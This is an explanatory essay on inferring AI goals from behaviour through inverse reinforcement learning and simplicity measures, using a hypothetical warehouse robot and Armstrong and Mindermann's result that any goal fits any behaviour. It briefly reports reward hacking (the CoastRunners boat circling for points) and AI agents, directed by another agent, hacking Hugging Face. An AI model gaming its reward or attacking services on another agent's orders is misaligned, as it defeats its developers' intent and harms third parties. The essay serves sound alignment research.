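# Is Parsimony a Sound Guide to an AI System's Goals?

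## Inferring a goal from behaviour, and what makes one goal simpler than another

Goal inference is the attempt to work out what a person, animal or machine is trying to bring about by watching what it does. People do this constantly, mostly without method, while AI researchers use mathematics. Both find that more than one goal fits the behaviour they have seen. The usual solution is parsimony, often called Ockham's razor, which means preferring the hypothesis that is simplest by some stated measure. Whether this leads to the right goal is disputed.

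In a hypothetical warehouse, software sends a robot to a shelf, where a worker loads a box, and the robot then finds its own way. The dock where the boxes should go and the robot's charger are in the same corner of the building. When the aisles are clear, the robot drives down the main aisle and delivers the box to the dock. When they are crowded, it usually takes a side aisle to the charger and stays there with the box still loaded. Most trips happen during quiet hours, so the robot usually delivers its box.

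One observer concludes that the robot wants to deliver boxes and makes mistakes in a crowd. Another concludes that it wants to stay near its charger. The charger goal also explains the quiet trips, because the main aisle is then the quickest way to that corner and the dock is close enough to the charger to count as near. The delivery goal does not predict the trips that end at the charger, and the charger goal does not predict the crowded trips on which the robot pushed on to the dock, although the side aisle would have got it to the charger sooner. These trips are exceptions, meaning observed acts that a goal hypothesis does not predict and that the observer must attribute to error or to a further goal.

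It matters little who is right while the warehouse stays as it is. But suppose the owners move the charger to the far end of the building. A robot that wants to deliver will still go to the dock on quiet days, while a robot that wants to stay near its charger will stop delivering. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give this as the reason for attributing goals to AI systems, since a goal helps predict what a system will do in novel situations, including those that developers cannot test thoroughly in advance. The right repair also depends on the robot's goal. An owner who thinks the robot is making mistakes will improve its steering in crowds, but if the robot wants to stay near its charger, better steering will only help it get there.

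Agents built on language models already pose the same puzzle. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes to a goal square. One version contained a key but no door for it to open. The agent reached the goal square on 98.9 percent of runs, yet it picked up the useless key on 17 percent, and three quarters of its wasted moves led towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal square and a key lay on one of them, the agent picked it up on 67 percent of runs. These results could reflect a mistake, perhaps a habit from puzzles in which keys do open doors, or a weak second goal of collecting keys.

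### The problem Ng and Russell posed

A policy is the rule, observed or assumed, that determines what a system does in each situation. A reward function expresses a goal as numbers for how good each situation or act is for the system, such as 1 for a box at the dock and 0 for everything else. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses "planner" to mean whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the system's mistakes and biases. The observer who thinks the goal is delivery pairs a reward for boxes at the dock with a planner that makes mistakes in crowds. The observer who thinks the goal is the charger pairs a different reward with a planner that has different faults. Both pairs produce roughly the same policy, which is all an observer can see.

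Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which engineers supply the reward function and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its standard form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer knows the possible states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also has either the complete policy or a finite set of recorded trajectories. The task is to find the reward function, assuming that the behaviour is optimal.

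Their central theorem, which Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, describes every reward function that fits. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state, and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. P_π is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the system follows its policy, P_a is the same table when it takes some action a, and I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

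(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the system can expect from each state if it follows its policy. So the inequality requires that, from every state, the policy's next move lead to an expected total at least as high as any other move would.

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition because the left side is then zero, and any other constant reward satisfies it for the same reason. If nothing matters to a system, it can do anything without doing worse than it might have. Multiplying a fitting reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, gives another reward that fits. Amin and Singh point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in different units. Because the condition is linear, the sum of two fitting rewards also fits. So on quiet days, the delivery reward, the charger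 reward and every blend of the two fit the robot's policy.

A change of units does no harm, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a family of ambiguities that do. Starting from any reward function, we can assign any number h to each state. We then adjust the reward for each action by subtracting the h of the state the system leaves and adding the discounted average h of the states the action leads to. Over a long run these adjustments cancel, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so the best policy stays the same and nobody can detect h by watching the system. But the adjustments were calculated from where actions led in the old environment. If an aisle is closed, they no longer cancel, and two reward functions that agreed on every act now make different acts best.

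Economists study the same problem when they infer people's preferences from their behaviour in order to predict what they will do after a change. Rawat and Rust describe an example from Denmark, where the very high tax on new cars had hardly varied, so there was no record of how people would respond to a lower one. Researchers inferred what car owners wanted from what they did under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under rates that had never been tried. A record of habits alone could not have produced that forecast, and wrong preferences would have produced a wrong forecast, however well they fitted past behaviour.

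All this assumes that the system makes no mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner. So if the planner is also unknown, even the inequality above no longer constrains the reward.

Ng and Russell rejected the zero reward and used rules of thumb to choose among the other rewards that fit. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they preferred rewards under which the observed action is much better than the next best one. They also penalised the total size of the rewards, which pushes most of them to zero and leaves only a few states with nonzero rewards. IRL thus used simplicity as a tie-breaker from the start. Ng and Russell also had reason to expect a compact answer, because they considered the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

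### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Unlike a tie-breaker, a probability indicates how confident to be in a hypothesis. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observations if the hypothesis is true. The prior is the probability an observer assigns to the hypothesis before seeing the observations, and the posterior is the probability they assign afterwards. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood.

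Suppose a chess program gives away its queen early in a game, and an observer considers two possible goals. The program may be playing to win, or someone may have set it to lose so as to flatter beginners. A program of this strength throws away its queen in 2 percent of the games it tries to win and 60 percent of those it tries to lose. These likelihoods, 0.02 and 0.60, are not the probabilities of the two goals and need not add up to one. Programs that play to lose are rare, so the observer starts with a prior of 0.95 for winning and 0.05 for losing. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.030. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.049, gives posteriors of about 0.39 for winning and 0.61 for losing. The observer ends up only mildly convinced that the program is playing to lose, even though that goal makes the lost queen thirty times as probable.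 If the prior for losing had been 0.01, its posterior would have been 0.23, and it would still have been more probable that the program was playing to win and had blundered.

The 2 percent figure came from an assumption about how often the program blunders. A goal gives probabilities to acts only when combined with a planner. Statisticians would call a set of such assumptions about how hidden causes produce the observations a process model, and every likelihood depends on one.

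In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the same reasoning to whole reward functions. Its method starts from a prior over rewards and produces a probability distribution over them, whereas Ng and Russell's method produced a single reward function. Rawat and Rust report that, in Bayesian terms, the older method's wide-margin rule picks the reward function with the highest posterior under one particular prior, one that favours rewards with few nonzero entries. The rule therefore contains an assumption about what goals are like, though it had looked like a convenience.

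An appeal to simplicity can therefore be a claim about priors (simple goals are more common) or about likelihoods (simple goals make the observed behaviour more probable). Support for one claim does not count as support for the other.

### Five measures of simplicity

The philosopher Elliott Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, separated three questions: what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, why the difference should affect belief, and how much weight it deserves against other considerations. People arguing about a machine's goals tend to say little about the first question, though at least five measures of simplicity are in use.

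An observer can count the exceptions to each candidate goal and prefer the goal with the fewest. Biologists use a similar measure when they prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes (Sober, 2026, *Ockham's Razor*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

An observer can instead count goals. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* calls ontological parsimony, the number of kinds of things that a theory postulates. The count depends on how finely the observer divides goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. In the warehouse, an observer could count "stay near the charger" and "keep away from people" as two goals, or as the single goal "keep safe".

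Statisticians measure a hypothesis's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, the numbers, such as an error rate, that an observer can tune to make it fit the data. Sober traces this idea's influence to Hirotugu Akaike, who showed in 1973 how to estimate a model's accuracy on new data from its fit and its number of parameters. A theory with enough parameters can fit any data perfectly, but such theories often predict badly. A model with many parameters can still succeed, though. Researchers modelled the routes that Google Maps users prefer by fitting 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL.

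Description length, also called Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the reward function and planner together, because a short reward function may need a long planner to account for the behaviour.

The last measure of simplicity is psychological. The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan held that we should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough to explain it. Applied to machines, Morgan's canon favours the goal that requires the least sophisticated inner life.

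The robot shows how far these measures can part company.

| Measure | Deliver, with mistakes | Stay near the charger | Simpler goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | Crowded trips that end at the charger (the larger share) | Crowded trips that end at the dock (the smaller share) | Charger |
| Goals | One | One | A tie |
| Adjustable parameters | An error rate in crowds | An error rate in crowds, and the distance that counts as near | Delivery |
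| Description length | Needs a definition of a box and of its handover | Needs only a distance from one point | Probably charger |
| Psychology | Keeps track of a load and its destination | Returns to a beacon | Charger |

Some of these verdicts are fragile. A third observer might attribute two goals to the robot, delivering boxes and avoiding crowds. The trips to the charger would then no longer count as errors, but the explanation would need an extra goal. The verdict on description length also depends on the programming language. Warehouse software that already marks each box as "delivered" can express the delivery reward in a single word, so delivery may well be the shorter goal in that language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that switching languages changes description lengths by at most a constant, which can be arbitrarily large. For two goals as short as the robot's, that constant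 could easily exceed the difference in length between them.

The same problem arises outside robotics. Sober describes it in general terms: one theory explains two sets of observations with a single complicated process, while its rival uses two simple ones. Each theory is simpler in one respect, since one has fewer processes and the other has simpler ones. So "the simplest goal that fits" does not identify a goal until someone specifies how to measure simplicity.

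### What a claim about a goal may mean

Our two observers may also mean different things by "The robot wants to deliver." It could be a summary used to predict the robot's behaviour, a claim about its training, or a claim about something inside the machine.

As a summary, it means only that treating the robot as a deliverer predicts its behaviour well. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a formal version by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a system is goal-directed towards an end to the extent that assuming it optimises for that end predicts its behaviour well. They conclude that a score of this kind shows how well a model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. By contrast, *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, the usefulness of ascribing agency is at least good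 evidence that the agency is real.

Simplicity, at least in the sense of having few adjustable parameters, has its clearest role when an attributed goal is a summary of behaviour. Such a summary is meant to predict, and Akaike gave a reason why models with fewer parameters often predict better. But if two summaries predict equally well, there may be no further fact that makes one of them right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) raise this possibility for the beliefs and goals of current language models in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*.

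A claim about the training concerns either the reward function that developers used or the result they hoped for, and these can differ. Armstrong and Mindermann mention CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which developers wanted a program to race but rewarded it for its score. The program discovered that it could score highly by crashing round in circles, so it never finished the course. Anyone with access to the code can look up the training reward instead of inferring it from simplicity. For an outsider, simplicity is fair evidence of that reward, but the inference relies on the fact that engineers often write simple reward functions by hand.

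*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents set about hacking the website Hugging Face. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them that goal. The paper uses the incident to dispute some people's view that the human operator's aim is the only goal involved.

The most demanding claim is that the robot contains some internal state that represents boxes at the dock and steers its movements accordingly. Smith and colleagues illustrate the difference between behaviour and internal mechanism with a dog that whines at the door, gets let out, and then plays in the garden. The dog may intend its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical, since a dog that keeps whining regardless has probably just learned that whining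 works. With machines, researchers can also look inside. Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of their maze agent and recovered a rough map showing the agent's position and the goal square.

A simple summary of behaviour is evidence of such a state only if we also assume that whatever built the machinery tends to build machinery that is simple by the same measure. If the robot's makers trained it by a method that favours short programs, the shorter description deserves some credit as a guess about its internal workings, but it may deserve none if the method favours whatever scores well soonest.

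## The case that the simplest goal is a good guide

Anyone who wants to predict a system from its goal has to prefer some of the goals that fit its observed behaviour over others, however long they watch it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) points out that even an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour cannot identify the reward function. The warehouse owner could watch the robot for years in the old layout and still have to choose between goals to predict what it will do after the charger moves. Defenders of parsimony infer that the only open question is which preference to adopt, and they have several reasons for preferring simple goals.

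### How early IRL methods chose

Ng and Russell turned their preference into an optimisation problem, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate in full. In the notation of the previous section, the observer looks for the reward R that maximises

Σ_s min_a [(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal. The square bracket is the left side of Ng and Russell's inequality at state s, and the minimum over a picks out the best alternative action. The first sum is therefore the margin they wanted to be wide. The second is the total size of the rewards, and λ is the price of each unit. The observer also has to cap the size of each reward, since otherwise doubling all the rewards would double the score and there might be no best answer.

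A corridor of three squares, A, B and C, is enough to show what λ does. Suppose a robot can step only left or right, stays where it is when it meets a wall, and always steps right. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expression works out as

3.8 R(C) − 1.8 R(B) − 2 R(A) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)| + |R(C)|).

Let every reward lie between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1.8, the best answer is 1 for C and −1 for both A and B, meaning that the robot likes C and dislikes the other two. Between 1.8 and 2, the penalty on B's reward outweighs what that reward adds, so it becomes zero. Between 2 and 3.8, only C has a nonzero reward, and most people who saw the robot would say it wants to get to C. Above 3.8, every reward is zero, so the robot has no goal.

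Zhu and colleagues prove that λ always has a threshold above which the answer is the zero reward. They recommend setting λ just below this threshold to get the simplest nonzero reward. In one test, they chose a reward for a grid of 256 squares, computed the best policy, and tried to recover the reward from the policy alone. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match, and its best policy agreed with the original policy on 94 percent of squares.

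The method has trouble when a system pursues one target after another, because a single reward may not make all its moves optimal. The method will then probably return a reward of zero everywhere. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by splitting the record wherever the target changes and fitting a separate reward to each segment, but the observer then has to decide where one goal ends and the next begins.

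People also make mistakes, which Ng and Russell's condition does not allow. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, handled mistakes by giving every possible path a probability. They described a path ζ by a list of counts f_ζ, such as miles of fast road and number of left turns. A list of weights θ indicates how much the driver likes or dislikes each feature. The reward for a path, θᵀf_ζ, is the sum of each count times its weight, and the probability of the path is

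P(ζ | θ) = exp(θᵀf_ζ) / Z(θ).

Z(θ) is the sum of the numerator over all available paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Two paths with equal rewards are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as probable. A poor path has a small but nonzero probability, so one wrong turn does not rule out a goal. The observer then picks the weights that give the recorded trips the highest probability.

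Many probability distributions can match the average counts in the record. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread of them, so the model favours some paths over others only as much as is needed to match the counts. This limits what the observer assumes, which is a form of parsimony, but it doesn't necessarily produce a short list of rewards.

It also depends on a model of how the agent chooses. Suppose a driver has three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A rival rule, which Ramachandran and Amir used for Bayesian IRL, divides the probability equally at each junction, so the route with its own first turn gets one half and the other two get one quarter each. The two rules therefore assign different likelihoods to the same route, even though the driver's goal is the same.

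Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on the trips of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 features to describe roads and turns. On trips not used for fitting, the model's most probable route covered an average of 79 percent of the distance the driver took, compared with 72 percent for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route. The model achieved this with only a couple of dozen weights, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. A causal version of the method was still the most popular form of IRL in 2022, according to Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published that year.

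But the need for some preference does not show that it should be for simplicity. For example, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, take a bounded set of the rewards that fit and average the policies they lead to in a new setting. Good prediction also does not show that the method has found the driver's real weights. Ziebart and colleagues guarantee that their model will do as well as the drivers by the drivers' own standards, whatever those are, even if the fitted weights are wrong.

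### Goals as compressed behaviour

A better reason for preferring simplicity comes from what a goal is for. Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) starts with a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the strays. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so nine strays add about ninety bits and the message is still far shorter than 900 bits. With more than about ninety strays, listing them this way saves nothing. Dennett holds that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot copy, even if nobody has thought of that description.

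Dennett applies the same test to beliefs and desires. Taking the intentional stance towards a system means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it believes and wants, and predicting that it will do what serves those wants. He imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule. Predicting the computer's moves from that rule would mean calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognises it as a chess player only has to work out the best move for white. That prediction will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but like the stray dots, these errors are acceptable because the prediction takes so much less calculation.

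Description length combines two of the measures of simplicity in the previous section. A goal is a short description of behaviour, and every exception makes that description longer. An observer can weigh each exception by the number of bits needed to record it, and need not decide separately how much it matters.

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, apply this way of thinking to coding agents built on language models. These agents break a task into parts, write code, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. A natural description of this behaviour is that the agent wants to meet the user's specification and has beliefs about the code. But Goldstein and Levinstein warn that pretraining, fine-tuning, system prompts and user instructions all shape the behaviour at once. The apparent goal may therefore be a patchwork, in which case a short description would leave out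 a lot.

Ng and Russell describe the reward function as succinct and transferable, which is the compression argument applied to inverse reinforcement learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function is more succinct and transferable than a policy. In their driving example, copying a driver's exact path is useless on the next trip because the traffic will be different, but keeping a safe distance and staying away from the kerb still make sense. They also mention a theory that explains primates' limb movements by a single aim, moving as smoothly as possible.

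A simple goal can take much less information to describe than the behavior it produces. One of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds was a grid of 16,384 squares. A policy for it has to specify a move on every square, whereas the reward took only 64 numbers, most of them zero. However, Abbeel and Ng generated the rewards themselves and made them sparse on purpose, so the example doesn't show how often goals are this simple.

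Dennett describes a limit to the argument from compression. Suppose Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated pattern and makes few. Both can win money by betting on what comes next, so both patterns are real by Dennett's test. He thinks the same can happen when two people interpret someone's beliefs and desires. Their interpretations may predict about equally well over the long run and still disagree about important acts, and no deeper fact would make one of them correct. Compression can therefore support the claim that a system has a goal without showing which of two goals it has.

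The argument from transfer also has a gap. The system's real reward function will carry over to a new environment, but the shortest reward function that fits its behavior may not. "Stay near the charger" is probably the shorter description of the warehouse robot's goal. If its real goal is to deliver boxes, an owner who relies on the shorter description will predict its behavior incorrectly on the first quiet day after the charger moves.

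### Why fewer parameters can predict better

Akaike's theorem gives a more exact reason for preferring simple models. Sober, in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*, states it as follows:

estimated predictive accuracy of M = log P(data | L(M)) − k.

M is a model with k adjustable parameters, and L(M) is M with those parameters set to the values that fit the data best. The first term is the natural logarithm of the probability of the data under L(M). Predictive accuracy is how well the model will predict new data, on average, after being fitted to old data. Fitting always captures some accidents that will not happen again, so a model does better on old data than it will on new data, and subtracting k corrects for this.

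Sober illustrates the problem with fifty pennies, each tossed once. Suppose 28 land heads. One model gives all the pennies the same probability of heads, and the best-fitting value is 28/50, or 0.56. The log-likelihood is 28 ln 0.56 + 22 ln 0.44, which is about −34.3, and subtracting 1 for the model's single parameter gives a score of −35.3. Another model gives each penny its own probability of heads. The best fit is 1 for every penny that landed heads and 0 for every penny that landed tails. This model fits perfectly, with a log-likelihood of 0, but subtracting 50 for its fifty parameters gives a score of −50.

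The model with one shared bias scores higher because it would better predict a second round of tosses. The model with fifty biases predicts that every penny will land as it did before, and if the pennies are fair, the chance of this is about one in a quadrillion. Even −50 is too high a score for that model, because Akaike's estimate is reliable only when there are many observations for each parameter.

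The same reasoning can favour one goal over many. An office agent might do twenty kinds of task, ten times each, and follow its instructions 180 times out of 200. One observer might suppose that it always aims to follow instructions and slips at a constant rate. Another allows a different goal for each kind of task, and so needs twenty rates. If the agent slips once on each kind of task, the two models fit equally well, with a log-likelihood of −65.0. Subtracting one point for each rate gives the single goal a score of −66.0 and the twenty goals a score of −85.0.

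Now suppose that all twenty slips come from two kinds of task, in which the agent never follows its instructions. The single goal still scores −66.0, but the model with twenty goals fits perfectly and scores −20. A model with one goal for those two kinds of task and another for the rest scores −2, though this somewhat exaggerates its advantage, because the observer chose the two kinds after seeing the record. Akaike's criterion now counts against the simplest goal because the same number of exceptions is concentrated in two kinds of task.

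Akaike's estimate gives the defender of parsimony a principled way to decide when an extra goal is worth including. It does not show that the simpler model is true. As Sober stresses, the model with fifty biases must be true, because it allows the pennies to have any biases, including equal ones. The shared-bias model is a special case of it, so it cannot be more probable. An observer may therefore have good reason to predict with a single goal while believing that the truth is more complicated. Akaike's estimate also assumes that the new data will come from the same process as the old. A high score in the old warehouse is a reason to expect good predictions there, but not in the warehouse the owner asked about, where the charger is in a different place.

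### Solomonoff's universal prior

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff found a way to predict without first choosing a short list of models. His method considers every program that a computer could run and gives shorter programs more weight. For a record x, written as a string of zeros and ones, the weight is

M(x) = Σ_p 2^(−|p|),

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than its rival counts for about a thousandth as much. To predict the next digit, the observer compares the total weight of the programs that continue the record with a 1 to the total weight of those that continue it with a 0.

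Solomonoff proved that this method predicts very well. Suppose the record comes from a process that a computer could simulate, possibly with an element of chance, and the shortest program for that process is K bits long. At each step, the method's error is the difference between the probability it gives to the next digit being 1 and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors over an endless future is at most K × (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35K. If K is 1,000, the sum is at most 347, so on average the method can be off by 0.5 or more on fewer than 1,400 occasions, however long the record grows. The proof works because the mixture already includes the true process, with a weight of about 2^(−K), so the mixture's predictions can never be much worse overall than those of the true process.

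This is about as general a vindication as a defender of parsimony could want. An observer who weights hypotheses by their simplicity will learn to predict any system whose behaviour a computer could generate, without knowing in advance what kind of system it is. No real computer can carry out this method, because none can calculate M exactly, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

However, the theorem is about predicting the digits of the record, which do not include the robot's goal. One program may produce the robot's movements from a wish to deliver and a fault in its steering, while another produces exactly the same movements from a wish to be near the charger. Both add their weight to the same predictions, and the error bound holds whichever of them is right. The bound also limits only the total error, not its timing, so the errors could all fall in the week after the charger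 moves, when the owner most needs a good prediction. If the charger never moves, the bound does not cover what the robot would have done if it had moved. The theorem also does not imply that the robot's own program is short. Some researchers think that neural networks have a bias towards simple functions, but that is a claim about how training works and needs separate evidence.

### The donor who needs excuses

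People seem to use simplicity to infer goals when they judge someone's character, often with good results. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher who disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's argument against Ockham's razor, gives the example of a donor who seems to care about the poor. The donor gives little, gives where others will notice, and gives in ways that do little good. Someone who believes the donor is altruistic needs a separate excuse for each of these facts, while a wish to look generous, to others and to oneself, explains them all. Most people would conclude that the donor does not care much about the poor, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be relying on something like Ockham's razor. He concedes that a single case cannot show that simplicity is always enough.

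Simplicity may not be what persuades us here. Suppose each of the three facts has a probability of 0.8 if the donor wants to look generous and 0.3 if the donor is an altruist, and that the facts are independent once we know the goal. All three together then have a probability of 0.51 on the first hypothesis and 0.027 on the second. The facts are about nineteen times as probable if the donor wants to look generous, so an observer who never thought about simplicity would favour that explanation just as strongly.

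The result also depends on the three excuses being independent. A single employer's giving scheme could explain all three facts if it caps the amount, publishes donors' names and picks a poor charity. If a quarter of altruistic donors give through such a scheme, the probability of the three facts under altruism rises to about 0.27, and the wish to look good is only about twice as likely as altruism.

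## The case that simplicity cannot tell goals from mistakes

An observer who calls the donor's stinginess a lapse must already have some idea of how altruists go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that every inference from behaviour to goals needs an assumption of this kind, and that a preference for simple hypotheses cannot replace it. They were writing about machines that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies equally when people infer a machine's goals from its behaviour.

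### Any goal fits any behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, a planner p applied to a reward function R gives a policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer must recover p and R from π. To make this as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer already knows what the system does in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

Even then, any reward function fits any policy, given a suitable planner (their Theorem 1). The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the observed policy whatever reward it receives. The theorem also shows that for any planner and any policy it can produce, some reward function makes it produce that policy. Observation therefore puts no limit on the reward and hardly any on the planner. The warehouse robot's behavior is consistent with wanting to deliver boxes, crush them, or see the building empty, as long as the observer can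 assume whatever faults fit that goal.

The same gap appears in the likelihood of a goal, which is

P(π | R) = Σ_p P(π | R, p) P(p).

Each term is the probability that a planner would produce the policy from R, multiplied by that planner's prior probability. Without priors for planners, such as the blunder rate assumed in the chess example, the sum cannot be calculated, and the behaviour cannot be evidence for or against any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be the case from what is the case without a further premise.

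They also ask how badly things could go for someone who acts on the wrong reward. The regret of a policy is the reward it forgoes:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s).

V*_R(s) is the highest total reward that any policy can expect from state s, and V^π_R(s) is the total that π can expect. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017, for agents with a corrupted reward signal, that every policy π satisfies

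max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ max_{π′,R} Reg(π′, R)(s).

So whatever a helper does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst helper could lose. Suppose a helper must finish one of the robot's trips by taking the box to the dock or to the charger, and one of these is worth 1 and the other −1. The largest possible loss is 2, and a helper who always picks the dock may lose that much. A helper who tosses a coin expects a reward of 0, so its expected loss is 1, half the maximum, whichever place is right. No other rule guarantees a smaller expected loss. This bound covers only the worst case and does not make large losses likely. A helper with some reason to think that delivery is the more probable goal would do better on average by choosing the dock.

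### The degenerate pairs

A prior that favours simple hypotheses usually overcomes other results of this type, known as no-free-lunch theorems. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NeurIPS 2018 thought that the theorem above added little to Everitt's, and that the paper's real contribution was to show that simplicity does not help here.

To show this, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three planner-reward pairs that they call degenerate, and a fourth that reverses the sensible pair. To illustrate them, suppose a simplified robot always goes to the dock when the aisles are clear and always takes the side aisle to the charger when they are crowded. The sensible account is that the robot values delivery and has a steering fault that diverts it in crowds.

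| Pair | Reward | Planner | Best behaviour by this reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery with mistakes | 1 for the dock, 0 for the charger | Picks the best act when clear; always takes the side aisle when crowded | Dock every time |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Goes to the dock when clear and the charger when crowded, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Rule-following | 1 for the dock when clear and for the charger when crowded, 0 otherwise | Picks the act with the highest immediate reward | What the robot does now |
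| Rule-following, reversed | −1 for the dock when clear and for the charger when crowded, 0 otherwise | Picks the act with the lowest immediate reward | Charger when clear, dock when crowded |
| Delivery, reversed | −1 for the dock, 0 for the charger | Picks the worst act when clear; always takes the side aisle when crowded | Charger every time |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour, but what an owner should do to help the robot get what it wants depends very much on which pair is correct. Under the rule-following reward, for example, the owner should leave the steering fault alone, because going to the charger in a crowd is part of the goal. That reward also leaves no exceptions, so an observer who counted exceptions would prefer it to the delivery reward.

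Description length does not eliminate these pairs, because a short program for the delivery pair can be converted into a program for either of them by adding only a few instructions. A list of what to do in each of the millions of situations a real robot faces would be far longer than a goal and a method of pursuing it, but the rule does not have to be a list. To get the pair with no goal, a programmer can run the delivery pair's planner on its reward, wrap the resulting policy in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward of zero. In effect, the new program describes a robot that does whatever a faulty deliverer would do but wants nothing. To get the rule-following pair, the programmer instead writes a reward of 1 for whichever act the policy picks and attaches a planner that looks for the highest reward.

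### How much depends on the language

How short the conversions are depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if each of the three conversions, and the reversal of both halves of a pair, adds at most c bits. By their Proposition 7, each degenerate pair in such a language is at most c bits longer than the shortest pair that fits the policy, because converting the shortest pair produces it. By Proposition 8, reversing both halves of any pair changes its length by at most c bits. The reversal cannot shorten the pair by more than that, because a second reversal restores the original and adds at most c bits.

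The propositions can fail without this condition. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible pair and every other pair takes a million symbols. Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann require only that the language have short ways to do a few basic things, such as apply a function, flip a sign and find the largest of several numbers. Ordinary programming languages have all of these.

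But the choice between even ordinary languages can change which of two pairs is shorter. Researchers in reinforcement learning write programs that maximise rewards, while many control engineers write ones that minimise costs. The delivery pair will probably be a little shorter than its reversal in a language with a built-in command for maximising, and a little longer in one that only has a command for minimising, though the robot is the same in both cases. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) goes further and finds no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses, however one defines simplicity, are more likely to be true. It also quotes a 2025 argument by Sterkenburg that statistical learning theory justifies Occam's razor without assuming that the truth is simple. But that argument, like Akaike's, concerns success at learning from data, and the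 five pairs agree on all the data.

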